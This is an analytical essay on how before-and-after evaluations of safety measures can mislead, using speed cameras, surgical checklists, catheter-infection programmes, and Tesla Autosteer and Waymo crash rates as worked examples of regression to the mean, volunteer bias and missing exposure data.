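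Few camera evaluations have good data for the gap between a site's selection and its camera's installation, so a related method also uses older data. It divides each site's history into an early period, the period that led to its selection, the wait for the camera, and the time with the camera in use. The analyst discards the selection period and compares the time with the camera against the early period and the wait.

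Allsop used a version of this method in a second report for the RAC Foundation, leaving out the three full years before each camera was installed. Road Safety GB's *Deaths and serious injuries down a quarter near speed cameras* (2013) reports that he found 27% fewer fatal and serious collisions near 551 fixed cameras, and 15% fewer injury collisions of all kinds. The *Daily Mail* focused on 21 cameras where collisions seemed to have risen, and suggested in its headline that cameras increase the risk of serious crashes. Picking the 21 worst results from 551 noisy ones tends to exaggerate harm in the same way that the winner's curse exaggerates benefits.

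*Speed cameras, regression-to-the-mean, and the Daily Mail (again)*, a post on the University of Cambridge statistics site Understanding Uncertainty, made the more careful criticism that Allsop had included the year of installation in the baseline. If a camera was installed in November, that year might include the collisions that had prompted its installation, which would exaggerate the benefit. Allsop replied that installation usually takes months and sometimes more than a year, so most collisions in the installation year came too late to influence the choice of site. He added that including any months when the camera was already working would make his estimate slightly too low, and he agreed to check the results without that year.

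Dave Finney, another advocate of the method, used slightly different periods. The Department for Transport's head of statistics called the framework both men used "straightforward and logical", according to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*. But Forster (2014), in *Evaluating road safety schemes*, reported that two papers using the method had reached contradictory conclusions.

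Records usually give the date of installation but not the years that officials looked at when they chose the site, which makes it harder to choose a baseline. Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards in casualty data*, explains that if the analyst discards too few years, some unlucky years stay in the baseline and make the camera look more effective. When he analysed London's cameras, he had to go back five years, and he then found no significant effect on injury collisions or on fatal and serious ones. With data from the partnerships in Allsop's report, however, he estimated reductions of 15% and 25% respectively, very close to Allsop's own estimates.

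In September 2014, London's transport authority announced that deaths and serious injuries at its camera sites had fallen by an average of 58%. Maher points out that these casualties had fallen by the same percentage across all of London.

An earlier London study did find a benefit. According to Allsop, its researchers matched each of 77 camera sites with a site that had a similar collision history and traffic but no camera. A control site with an equally bad record should be about equally likely to improve by luck, so the comparison removes most of the regression to the mean. The cameras reduced fatal and serious collisions by 21% and all injury collisions by 12%. The two London analyses may not conflict, because they used different methods and a result that is not significant does not rule out a modest benefit.

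### Why the estimates still differ

The estimated effect of speed cameras depends partly on how an analyst averages the sites. Hess and Polak (2007), in *Effects of speed limit enforcement cameras on accident rates*, studied 43 camera sites in Cambridgeshire with records going back to 1990. After removing the trend and seasonal variation, they added up the collision rates at all the sites and found a 31% reduction in injury accidents. When they averaged the percentage changes at each site instead, the reduction was only 15%, because quiet sites counted as much as busy ones. At one site with about one accident a year, the rate had risen by 336%. They preferred the 31% estimate, which gives busier sites more weight.

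Hess and Polak used long baseline periods before the cameras so that a few bad years would have little influence on the average. This reduces the error from regression to the mean but does not remove it, since the bad years are still included. They also used a separate method to estimate that regression to the mean could explain a fall of at most 9.7% over one year, when the actual fall was about 19%. That leaves a real benefit, though probably one smaller than 31%.

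Studies also differ in how much of the road network they cover. An early trial put 21 speed cameras on 85 kilometres of main roads in West London, and its evaluators compared the whole area with the rest of the city. Choosing camera sites that had been unlucky cannot bias this comparison, because the total includes lucky and unlucky sites. Allsop puts the net reduction in deaths and serious injuries at about 6.4% of the total on those main roads. This is smaller than the other figures, but it is a percentage of casualties on every main road in the area, including long stretches with no camera. It also accounts for drivers who changed their route. Mountain and colleagues estimated that about 5% of traffic at 62 sites elsewhere in Britain had moved to other roads, along with some of the collisions.

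Results vary from place to place, even when the same group of researchers uses the same method. Statisticians at Newcastle University used empirical Bayes at 56 mobile camera sites in Northumbria, where casualties had fallen by 32%, and credited the cameras with only a 7% fall. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, where casualties had fallen by 28%, they credited the cameras with a 20% fall. A later analysis of the same 22 sites raised this estimate to 24%.

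The group's latest study of North Yorkshire, published in York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025), is even more favourable. Casualties at 49 sites fell from 339 in the five years before mobile cameras were introduced to 209 in the five years after. The researchers attributed about 120 of the 130 fewer casualties to the cameras, a reduction of 36%. They put the combined share of regression to the mean and trend at 7%, although their totals imply about 3%.

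There are good reasons to expect a small correction here. Five years of data leave less room for luck than three, and the statisticians took their averages from the camera sites themselves before the cameras were installed, which partly answers Allsop's objection about comparable roads. The small allowance for trend is harder to accept. Casualties at these sites fell almost in a straight line from 2000 to 2023, and a decline that began long before the cameras would probably have continued without them. The statisticians estimated each site's trend from its own early records, and the sites averaged fewer than two casualties a year, so the estimates are very uncertain. Many of the later periods also include 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic reduced traffic.

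One site on the A61, where casualties fell from 33 to 7, accounts for about a fifth of the total benefit. At 15 of the 49 sites, casualties were higher than the model predicted they would have been without a camera, and at three of those they were significantly higher. The 36% figure is therefore a poor predictor of a camera's effect at the next site, and it may be too high even as an average.

Most of the corrected estimates still show a benefit. For fixed cameras, several of the methods give results consistent with a reduction of about 15 to 20% in injury collisions and about a quarter in fatal and serious ones, although London may be an exception. The evidence for mobile cameras is less consistent, which is understandable because drivers can see whether a van is there and speeds fall much less.

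### Did the effect fade?

To find out whether the cameras' real effect faded over time, Allsop examined 12 partnerships' records for 2007 to 2009. Deaths and serious injuries at their camera sites were typically about 70% below the baseline. For every 100 baseline casualties, he assumed that regression to the mean accounted for a drop of 25, and that the national decline reduced the remaining 75 by 30%, to 52.5. Only 30 occurred, so he credited the cameras with preventing the other 22.5.

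Allsop compared this 22.5% with a reduction of about 30% in 2004 and concluded that the cameras' effect had become somewhat smaller. He suggested that drivers were obeying the 30 mph limit better everywhere, that newer cameras had gone to less promising sites, and that the link between speed and serious injury on urban roads had weakened.

But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 22.5% is a share of the original baseline, while the 30% for 2004 already allows for the general decline. As a share of the 52.5 casualties expected without cameras, the later reduction is 43%. The partnerships were not a representative sample and the 25% for regression to the mean is an assumption, so the comparison is poor evidence that cameras became more effective, but it gives no reason to think that they became less effective. In surveys at various sites since 2004, traffic also sped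 up when a camera was visibly out of action, which suggests that working cameras were still slowing drivers down.

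## Surgical checklists: from volunteer hospitals to a mandate

Police put speed cameras on roads with bad records, whereas new hospital safety measures tend to start in hospitals that are willing to try them. Those hospitals may get better results than the rest would.

The Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008, is a well-studied example. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points in an operation. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

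### Eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results from eight hospitals that introduced the checklist, in Amman, Auckland, Ifakara (Tanzania), London, Manila, New Delhi, Seattle and Toronto. The researchers followed patients until discharge or for 30 days after surgery, whichever came first. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among the 3,955 treated afterwards. The proportion with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

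Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own recent past, without a control group. They decided against assigning operating rooms at random because the new habits would have spread from one room to another.

Atul Gawande, the senior author, said in Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) that there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes.

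The evidence on deaths was much weaker than the evidence on complications. The two death rates are based on only about 90 deaths, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 20% to 67%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The benefit also varied widely between hospitals. One hospital accounted for more than a third of the overall fall in complications. A later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, identifies it as the one in the Philippines. Before the checklist, 30% of its patients got antibiotics at the right time and 20.5% developed wound infections. Afterwards, 96% got them on time and 3.6% developed infections. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time can't make the same gain. Without the Philippine hospital, the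 average reduction in complications would have been about 29% instead of 36%.

At another hospital, in a high-income country, staff completed all six safety steps that the researchers tracked in 94% of operations, both before and after the checklist was introduced. The complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which nobody measured, may have been responsible. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

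### 101 hospitals in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist, which in effect made checklists compulsory. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had adopted one, and could analyse 101 of them. For each hospital, they compared operations in a three-month period ending three months before adoption with those in a three-month period starting three months after it. There were 109,341 operations in the periods before adoption and 106,370 in the periods after. They adjusted for differences in patients' age, health and type of surgery but, like Haynes and colleagues, had no control group.

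| | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 study, all eight hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| 2009 study, four high-income hospitals | 0.9% to 0.6% | 10.3% to 7.1% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. When deaths are this rare, an odds ratio of 0.91 means about 9% fewer deaths. For complications, the odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.03. Neither result was statistically significant.

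The interval for deaths includes reductions of up to about 20%, no effect, and a 3% increase. It excludes the 47% reduction in the 2009 study and the 43% reduction that an earlier analysis obtained by pooling three before-and-after studies.

Urbach and colleagues write that low statistical power cannot explain why they failed to reproduce the large effects. They are right about the large effects, but their study was too small to detect a modest one reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction from a death rate of 0.71%, they would have needed about 210,000 operations in each period, roughly twice what they had.

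Even a modest reduction would matter at Ontario's volume of surgery. If the checklist caused the observed fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, it would mean about 250 fewer deaths a year, and a 20% reduction would mean about 600. The study supports the conclusion that checklists did not halve deaths in Ontario, but not that they save no lives.

The interval for complications is narrower and excludes any reduction larger than 10%, though the underlying data are less reliable. Haynes and colleagues had a full-time, trained data collector in each hospital, whereas Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records. Complications missing from the records at random do not distort the percentage reduction, but false entries make any benefit look smaller. In the Ontario data, the odds of a complication after day surgery rose by a factor of 2.55 when hospitals introduced the checklist.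 There is no good reason to think a checklist could cause that, so hospitals may have changed how they recorded complications.

### Were the first hospitals unusually keen?

Volunteer bias works differently here than in the workplace wellness programmes, where the employees who joined were already healthier. A before-and-after study compares each hospital with itself, so the result is not biased if volunteer hospitals have consistently lower death rates than others.

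Volunteer hospitals can still distort a before-and-after study if they were about to improve anyway. A hospital that agrees to test a checklist may also have just hired a new head of surgery or begun a campaign against infections. Its death rate would then have fallen without the checklist, so the study would overestimate the checklist's effect even at that hospital.

Volunteer hospitals may also benefit more from the checklist because their senior surgeons take it seriously. In that case, the estimate is correct for those hospitals but too high for hospitals whose surgeons resent the checklist.

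WHO chose the eight hospitals mainly to represent different regions and income levels, rather than for their enthusiasm, but each needed a local researcher willing to lead the project and managers who supported it. Each hospital also tested the checklist in only one to four operating rooms, out of as many as 39, and had good reason to choose rooms with cooperative staff.

To test whether enthusiasm mattered, Urbach and colleagues compared Ontario hospitals that had adopted the checklist before, around and after April 2010, assuming that early adopters were more enthusiastic. The checklist's effect did not differ substantially between the three groups. This is only weak evidence against the idea that enthusiasm makes a large difference, because each group contained only some of the hospitals and the estimate for all of them together was already imprecise.

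Being watched may also have improved care in the 2009 study, an influence known as the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room, so the observers themselves are unlikely to have caused the improvement. But all the surgical teams had been trained for the project, and the lead researchers had visited every hospital, which could have made staff more careful even with no observer present. Urbach and colleagues collected their outcome data from existing records, so researchers weren't observing the Ontario teams.

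Selective publication probably inflated the benefits reported in the wider literature. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. If checklists had no effect anywhere, chance alone would still give about five significant results among 101 hospitals, half of them favourable. If only the six hospitals with fewer complications had published their results, readers would have concluded that checklists work very well. Selective publication explains the results of small single-hospital studies better than those of the 2009 study, whose researchers chose all eight hospitals in advance and reported on every one.

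### Could a general trend explain the results?

Surgical death rates tend to fall over time, and neither study had a control group to show how much they would have fallen anyway. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year for this reason. They also noted that a large American surgical database showed no substantial change in deaths or complications during 2007. A general trend could hardly have cut deaths by almost half within months, so it explains little of the 2009 result.

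If surgical outcomes in Ontario were already improving, that trend would have made the checklist look more effective than it was, and could account for some of the 9% reduction. An improving trend therefore cannot have hidden a large benefit. Only a general worsening of surgical care would have hidden a benefit, and there is no sign that care was getting worse.

Too little time to master the checklist is not a convincing explanation either. Urbach and colleagues counted outcomes from three to six months after adoption, but they got similar results with longer and shorter periods. Haynes and colleagues had found a large benefit while counting from the first week.

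### Using the checklist or ticking the boxes

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted figures of this kind in an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The hospitals measured their own compliance, usually by having a nurse record whether the team had completed the list, which does not show whether the surgeon stopped to listen.

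Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 ran an educational programme or something similar, but the province did not require teams to train together. Hospitals in the 2009 study received much more than a checklist. The researchers first told each hospital where its care was deficient, then supplied a training video, held a teleconference and visited in person.

Poor use could, arithmetically, explain the whole gap in deaths. Suppose the checklist prevents 47% of deaths when a team uses it properly and none when a nurse merely ticks the boxes. Proper use in one out of five operations would then produce Ontario's 9% reduction, and proper use in two out of five would produce a 19% reduction, which is still within the confidence interval. The limit is stricter for complications. If proper use prevents 36% of them, Ontario's teams can have used the checklist properly in at most about 28% of operations,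 because a higher share would have reduced complications by more than the interval allows.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, even though it was compulsory. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a complete checklist had far lower odds of dying (an odds ratio of 0.23), while those with no checklist had higher odds (1.57).

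The Dutch result may reflect which patients had completed checklists rather than any benefit from completing them. A team is most likely to skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily and time is short, and such patients often die whatever the team does. Their absence lowers the death rate among patients with completed checklists, even if the checklist has no effect. Urbach and colleagues also suspect that this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

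If Ontario's result is mainly due to surgical teams using the checklist poorly, the 2009 estimate may have been right and the province should train them. If the eight hospitals were improving for other reasons, the estimate was too high and better training would achieve less than expected. The Ontario data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they contain no independent measure of how well teams used the checklist.

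### A randomised trial in Norway

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial with a proper control group. Five surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another in random order, so that departments still waiting could serve as controls. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations without the checklist to 11.5% with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

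The 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. In another 820 operations after the checklist's introduction, the team left out some or all of it. When Haugen and colleagues included these, the complication rate was 12.4%, still 38% lower than before.

Those two percentages imply that about 15% of the 820 operations without the full checklist led to complications. This is higher than the rate with the full checklist, as one would expect if teams skip it in difficult cases, but well below the original 19.9%. Partial use may have helped these patients. The types of surgery also differed between the two periods, partly because the orthopaedic department adopted the checklist early. Orthopaedic surgery, which has far fewer complications than heart surgery, made up 33% of the control operations and 55% of those with the full checklist.

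After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the type of surgery, the patient's health and the date, the odds of a complication were still 1.95 times as high without the checklist as with it. However, the adjusted analysis leaves out the 820 operations. It also treats every operation as independent, although patients in the same department share surgeons and routines. With only five departments, one that improved for reasons unrelated to the checklist could affect the result considerably, so the published interval of 1.59 to 2.40 is too narrow.

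The trial is good evidence that a well-organised introduction of the checklist can reduce complications, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of a mandate. The two hospitals had a standard training course and a research team, yet they completed the checklist in only 73% of operations.

### South Carolina and Scotland

South Carolina's checklist programme was voluntary. According to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths*, the organisers invited every hospital in the state to follow twelve steps, which included adapting the checklist to local needs, testing it on a small scale and coaching teams as they used it. Fourteen hospitals, which performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, finished all twelve.

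*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared hospitals that completed the programme with the state's other 44 hospitals. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the hospitals that completed the programme and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others. In relative terms, the two changes differed by 22%. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began, so the hospitals that completed it had not already been improving faster.

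But finishing the programme is a form of selection. A hospital needs stable management, cooperative surgeons and spare staff to complete twelve steps in three years, and each of these could also reduce deaths without a checklist. A hospital that loses its chief surgeon or runs short of nurses may drop out and have more deaths for the same reason. Similar trends before 2010 cannot rule this out, because the events that separated the two groups may have happened later. The researchers classified hospitals by whether they had finished by December 2013, the end of the period in which they counted deaths.

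The randomised wellness trial avoided this problem by counting everyone who could have joined. The same can be done roughly for South Carolina. If the fourteen hospitals did 40% of the surgery, the death rate across all 58 went from about 3.45% to 3.36%, a fall of less than 3%. Inviting every hospital therefore had an effect on the state as a whole that was much smaller than 22%. This does not show that the programme failed, since most hospitals never completed it and there is no other state for comparison.

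The results from South Carolina and Ontario are also closer than they seem. The South Carolina hospitals that completed the programme reduced their own death rate by 16%, which is within Ontario's confidence interval. The rest of the 22% comes from a statistically insignificant rise in deaths at the other hospitals.

Scotland provides the most favourable national result. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review from 2024, includes a study of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014. In that study, the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths after surgery. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement,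 so a general trend across Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation.

However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Better surgical techniques, like the checklist, would have helped only surgical patients. Deaths kept falling after the rollout ended, which is evidence against a novelty effect.

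*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* includes a one-week survey of more than 45,000 patients in 28 European countries, which found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries. The results from Ontario and South Carolina are both compatible with a 10 to 20% reduction in deaths in hospitals that use the checklist well. The halving of deaths in the 2009 study is too large an effect to expect from a mandate.

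### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

The surgical studies can only estimate the general trend indirectly. An English programme against catheter infections measured it, and the result changed how people understood the programme.

In Michigan's Keystone project, more than 100 intensive care units tried to prevent infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors place in large veins. Staff used a checklist of five practices, such as washing hands properly and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Infections fell sharply. England's version, Matching Michigan, ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 units. By the end, its adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% reduction.

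The English units joined in four groups at different times, so *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) could compare units in the programme with those still waiting. Infections were falling just as fast in the waiting units, and among patients who had caught them outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate. The organisers could have claimed the full 60% fall from a simple before-and-after comparison, but with the waiting units as controls they could not show that the programme had added anything.

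Earlier efforts contributed to the general trend. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units. They point out that the health department had recommended nearly the same practices since 2007, and that the government had been pressing hospitals to reduce infections for years before that. The comparison with waiting units therefore measured only what the programme added to existing efforts, which may be much less than the five practices achieved in total.

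England also ran the programme differently. Michigan's units met every six months for workshops lasting a day and a half or two days. English units attended two short training events and seldom joined the conference calls. Many staff saw the programme as yet another government order, and one consultant complained that "it was dumped on top of us from above". Of the 17 participating units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited, one transformed its practices, five stepped up work they were already doing, and eleven changed little.

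The Michigan study had no control group, so its result could also have reflected a general trend. In a later randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the Keystone programme reduced infections faster than the general trend, which suggests that the programme caused at least part of Michigan's reduction. The programme may well have worked in Michigan because the checklist was new to units there, and added little in England because units there had already had its main recommendations for two years.

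## Automated driving: a Tesla estimate that failed and a Waymo estimate that has held

Calculating a crash rate requires the cars' mileage, which statisticians call exposure, because a car that drives twice as far has twice as many chances to crash. The police files NHTSA used didn't include mileage for cars with the third brake light, so it used their other collisions as a substitute. In 2017, NHTSA published a crash rate for Tesla cars that left out tens of millions of miles, even though newer cars record their mileage and transmit it to the manufacturer.

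### Autosteer and the missing miles

Tesla's Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA describes Autopilot as Autosteer combined with a cruise control that maintains the car's distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to supervise both. Tesla sent Autosteer to many existing cars as a software update, so those cars were driven both before and after they had it.

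After a fatal crash involving Autopilot in Florida in May 2016, NHTSA investigated the system. In its closing report in January 2017, the agency stated that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the sentence on Twitter the same day.

NHTSA did not publish the data behind the claim. Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017, sued in June and received it in November 2018. The company's *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation, which used Tesla's data on 43,781 cars. Before Autosteer was installed, the cars had 86 airbag-deployment crashes in 64.8 million recorded miles, or 1.33 per million miles. Afterwards they had 192 in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million,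 which is 39% lower. The second rate covers all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on.

A crash rate is accurate only if the crashes and the miles come from the same driving. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and 10,000 miles after it, with 10 crashes in each period. The rate is 1 crash per million miles in both periods, so the update made no difference. But if the company has lost the pre-update mileage for 400 of the cars and kept all the crash records, the pre-update rate becomes 10 crashes over 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The update then seems to have cut the crash rate by 40%.

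Tesla's data had gaps of this kind. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla apparently gave the last reading before installation and the first reading after it instead, and one or both were missing for many cars.

| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
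| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one present | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Both missing | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

Another 135 cars had other combinations of missing readings. The 14,260 cars with only a later reading had 15 crashes before installation, and NHTSA counted those crashes but none of the miles the cars drove before installation. For the 8,881 cars with a gap, NHTSA left out the miles driven between the two readings, which add up to about 59 million, 2.6 times the earlier mileage it counted for those cars.

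The effect of the gap depends on how many of the missing miles were driven before the update. The first two groups in the table, 14,595 cars in all, had at least some recorded mileage before installation. Their crash rate fell by about 40% if they drove all 59 million missing miles after the update, rose by about 70% if they drove them all before it, and barely changed if the miles were split evenly. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gap was concentrated among the cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, and concluded that NHTSA had undercounted mileage before installation much more than mileage after it.

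### What the complete records show

Only the 5,714 cars with identical readings have complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. This reversal is weak evidence that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous, although news coverage focused on it.

These cars were 13% of the total and had 96 crashes, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4% to about 140%. They also had to stay on the road long enough to receive the update. If a crash wrecked a car before then, the data omit both the car and the crash, which makes the crash rate before the update too low. Of the 86 cars that had an airbag crash before installation, 83 were back in service afterwards. Quality Control Systems Corp. calls this remarkable, and it may mean that wrecked cars are missing.

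After allowing for mileage, Quality Control Systems Corp.'s statistical model estimated that the odds of a crash were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer, but it also implied, oddly, that driving further made a crash less likely. One explanation is that cars that crashed covered fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs. Another, which the company acknowledges, is that even these records are not accurate enough to measure the effect.

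Other problems affect the comparison in the opposite direction. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, and some of the earlier miles came from cars that did not yet have them. Those features could have reduced crashes on their own. NHTSA could have checked this by using Teslas of the same models and years that never got Autopilot as a control group, but it asked only about cars that did. In insurance records, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

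NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018, before it released the data. When the reanalysis appeared, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the report with interest and would comment as appropriate.

Unlike the brake light, Autosteer never had a reliable first estimate that later ones could shrink from. It could have helped, done harm or made no difference. Better mileage records would not have solved every problem, because crashes can also go unreported. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can disable the equipment that is supposed to report it to Tesla.

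### Waymo from 7 million to 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It regularly publishes its number of injury crashes, meaning crashes that hurt anyone inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever is at fault. It compares this number with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The first figure in the table below comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who later revised the figure. The Verge Today reported the June 2024 result, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reported the June 2025 result. The total in June 2025 was 96 million miles, according to EVMagz. Later figures come from successive editions of Waymo's Safety Impact page.

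| Data up to | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, first version | 7.1 million | 0.41 | 2.78 | 85% |
| October 2023, revised | 7.1 million | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% |
| June 2024 | 22 million | – | – | 73% |
| June 2025 | 96 million | – | – | 80% |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
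| March 2026 | 221 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

By the summer of 2024, the estimated reduction had fallen from 85% to 80% and then to 73%, as early estimates often do, but the early figures came from very few crashes. A rate of 0.41 per million miles over 7.1 million miles is about three crashes, and the revised rate is about four, so a single crash accounts for the difference. Human drivers would have had about 20 crashes over the same distance. Four crashes instead of 20 is compatible with a reduction of between about 49% and 95%.

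The 73% figure from June 2024 means roughly 18 crashes where human drivers would have had 65, and its interval is about 56% to 84%. Every later figure is within both intervals. The fall to 73% and the recovery to 82% could both be due to chance, although Waymo also changed its method in between.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo has no control group of human drivers making the same trips, so it builds a benchmark from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

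The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

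Waymo then corrects the benchmark for crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so police records cover only 68 of every 100, and the benchmark has to rise by about 47%. Waymo must report every alleged injury to NHTSA, so some correction is fair. The right size of the correction is uncertain, because the 32% is a national figure and under-reporting may differ between cities.

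The benchmark also depends on where in a city the cars drive. Taxis spend more time in dense districts, where everyone crashes more often. Since October 2024, Waymo has divided each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighted each cell's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that this raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

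The higher benchmark alone would have raised the June 2024 reduction from 73% to 79%. But the same release also began counting crashes with alleged injuries of unknown severity as injury crashes, which added as many as six older crashes. With all six included, the reduction would have been about 72%. The changes in method therefore explain at most about six points of the later rise to 82%, and possibly none of it.

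Together, the two corrections to the benchmark change the estimate more than moving from one edition to the next does. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in June 2026 would be about 74% instead of 82%. Without the location correction as well, it would be about 66%, assuming that correction still raises the benchmark by 29%. There are good reasons for both corrections, so 66% is probably too low, but it shows that the corrections did not create the benefit. Crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle are also 82% below their benchmark, which Waymo does not correct for under-reporting.

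### Calculating the rate for each quarter

Every edition covers all of Waymo's driverless miles since September 2020, so a change in the most recent months has only a small effect on the total. Suppose Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 221 million miles, but only 70% fewer over the 51 million miles in the latest quarter. Their crash rate would have risen by two-thirds, from 18% of the human rate to 30%, but the published reduction would still be 80%.

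Each edition publishes rates and percentages for each city, which are enough to work out whole numbers of crashes. Subtracting each edition's totals from the next edition's gives the crashes and miles for each new quarter. Waymo added Atlanta in the March 2026 edition, with 5.4 million miles and five injury crashes. Since some of these came from earlier quarters, the table below leaves Atlanta out and covers only Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The table applies each city's human crash rate from the June 2026 edition to all periods to keep the benchmark constant.

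| Period | Miles | Waymo injury crashes | Per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 455 | 79% |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 | 167 | 83% |
| January to March 2026 | 44.5 million | 29 | 0.65 | 166 | 82% |
| April to June 2026 | 47.5 million | 25 | 0.53 | 181 | 86% |

If anything, the cars' crash rate has improved, from 0.74 to 0.53, so the cumulative figure did not obscure a decline in safety. The difference could easily be chance, though (z is about 1.5). A crash that Waymo reclassified between editions would also appear in the wrong quarter, and with fewer than 30 crashes in each quarter, a few of these would noticeably change the rates.

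The 86% for the latest quarter may be too high. San Francisco's benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 between the last two editions, perhaps because Waymo had spread into quieter parts of the Bay Area, where human drivers also crash less. If so, a constant benchmark overstates how many crashes human drivers would have had in the new miles. With each edition's own benchmark, human drivers would have had about 141 crashes in the latest quarter, and the reduction is 82%. Even then, the confidence interval for the quarter rules out a reduction smaller than about 74%. A drop from 82% to 78% would be too small to detect in a single quarter.

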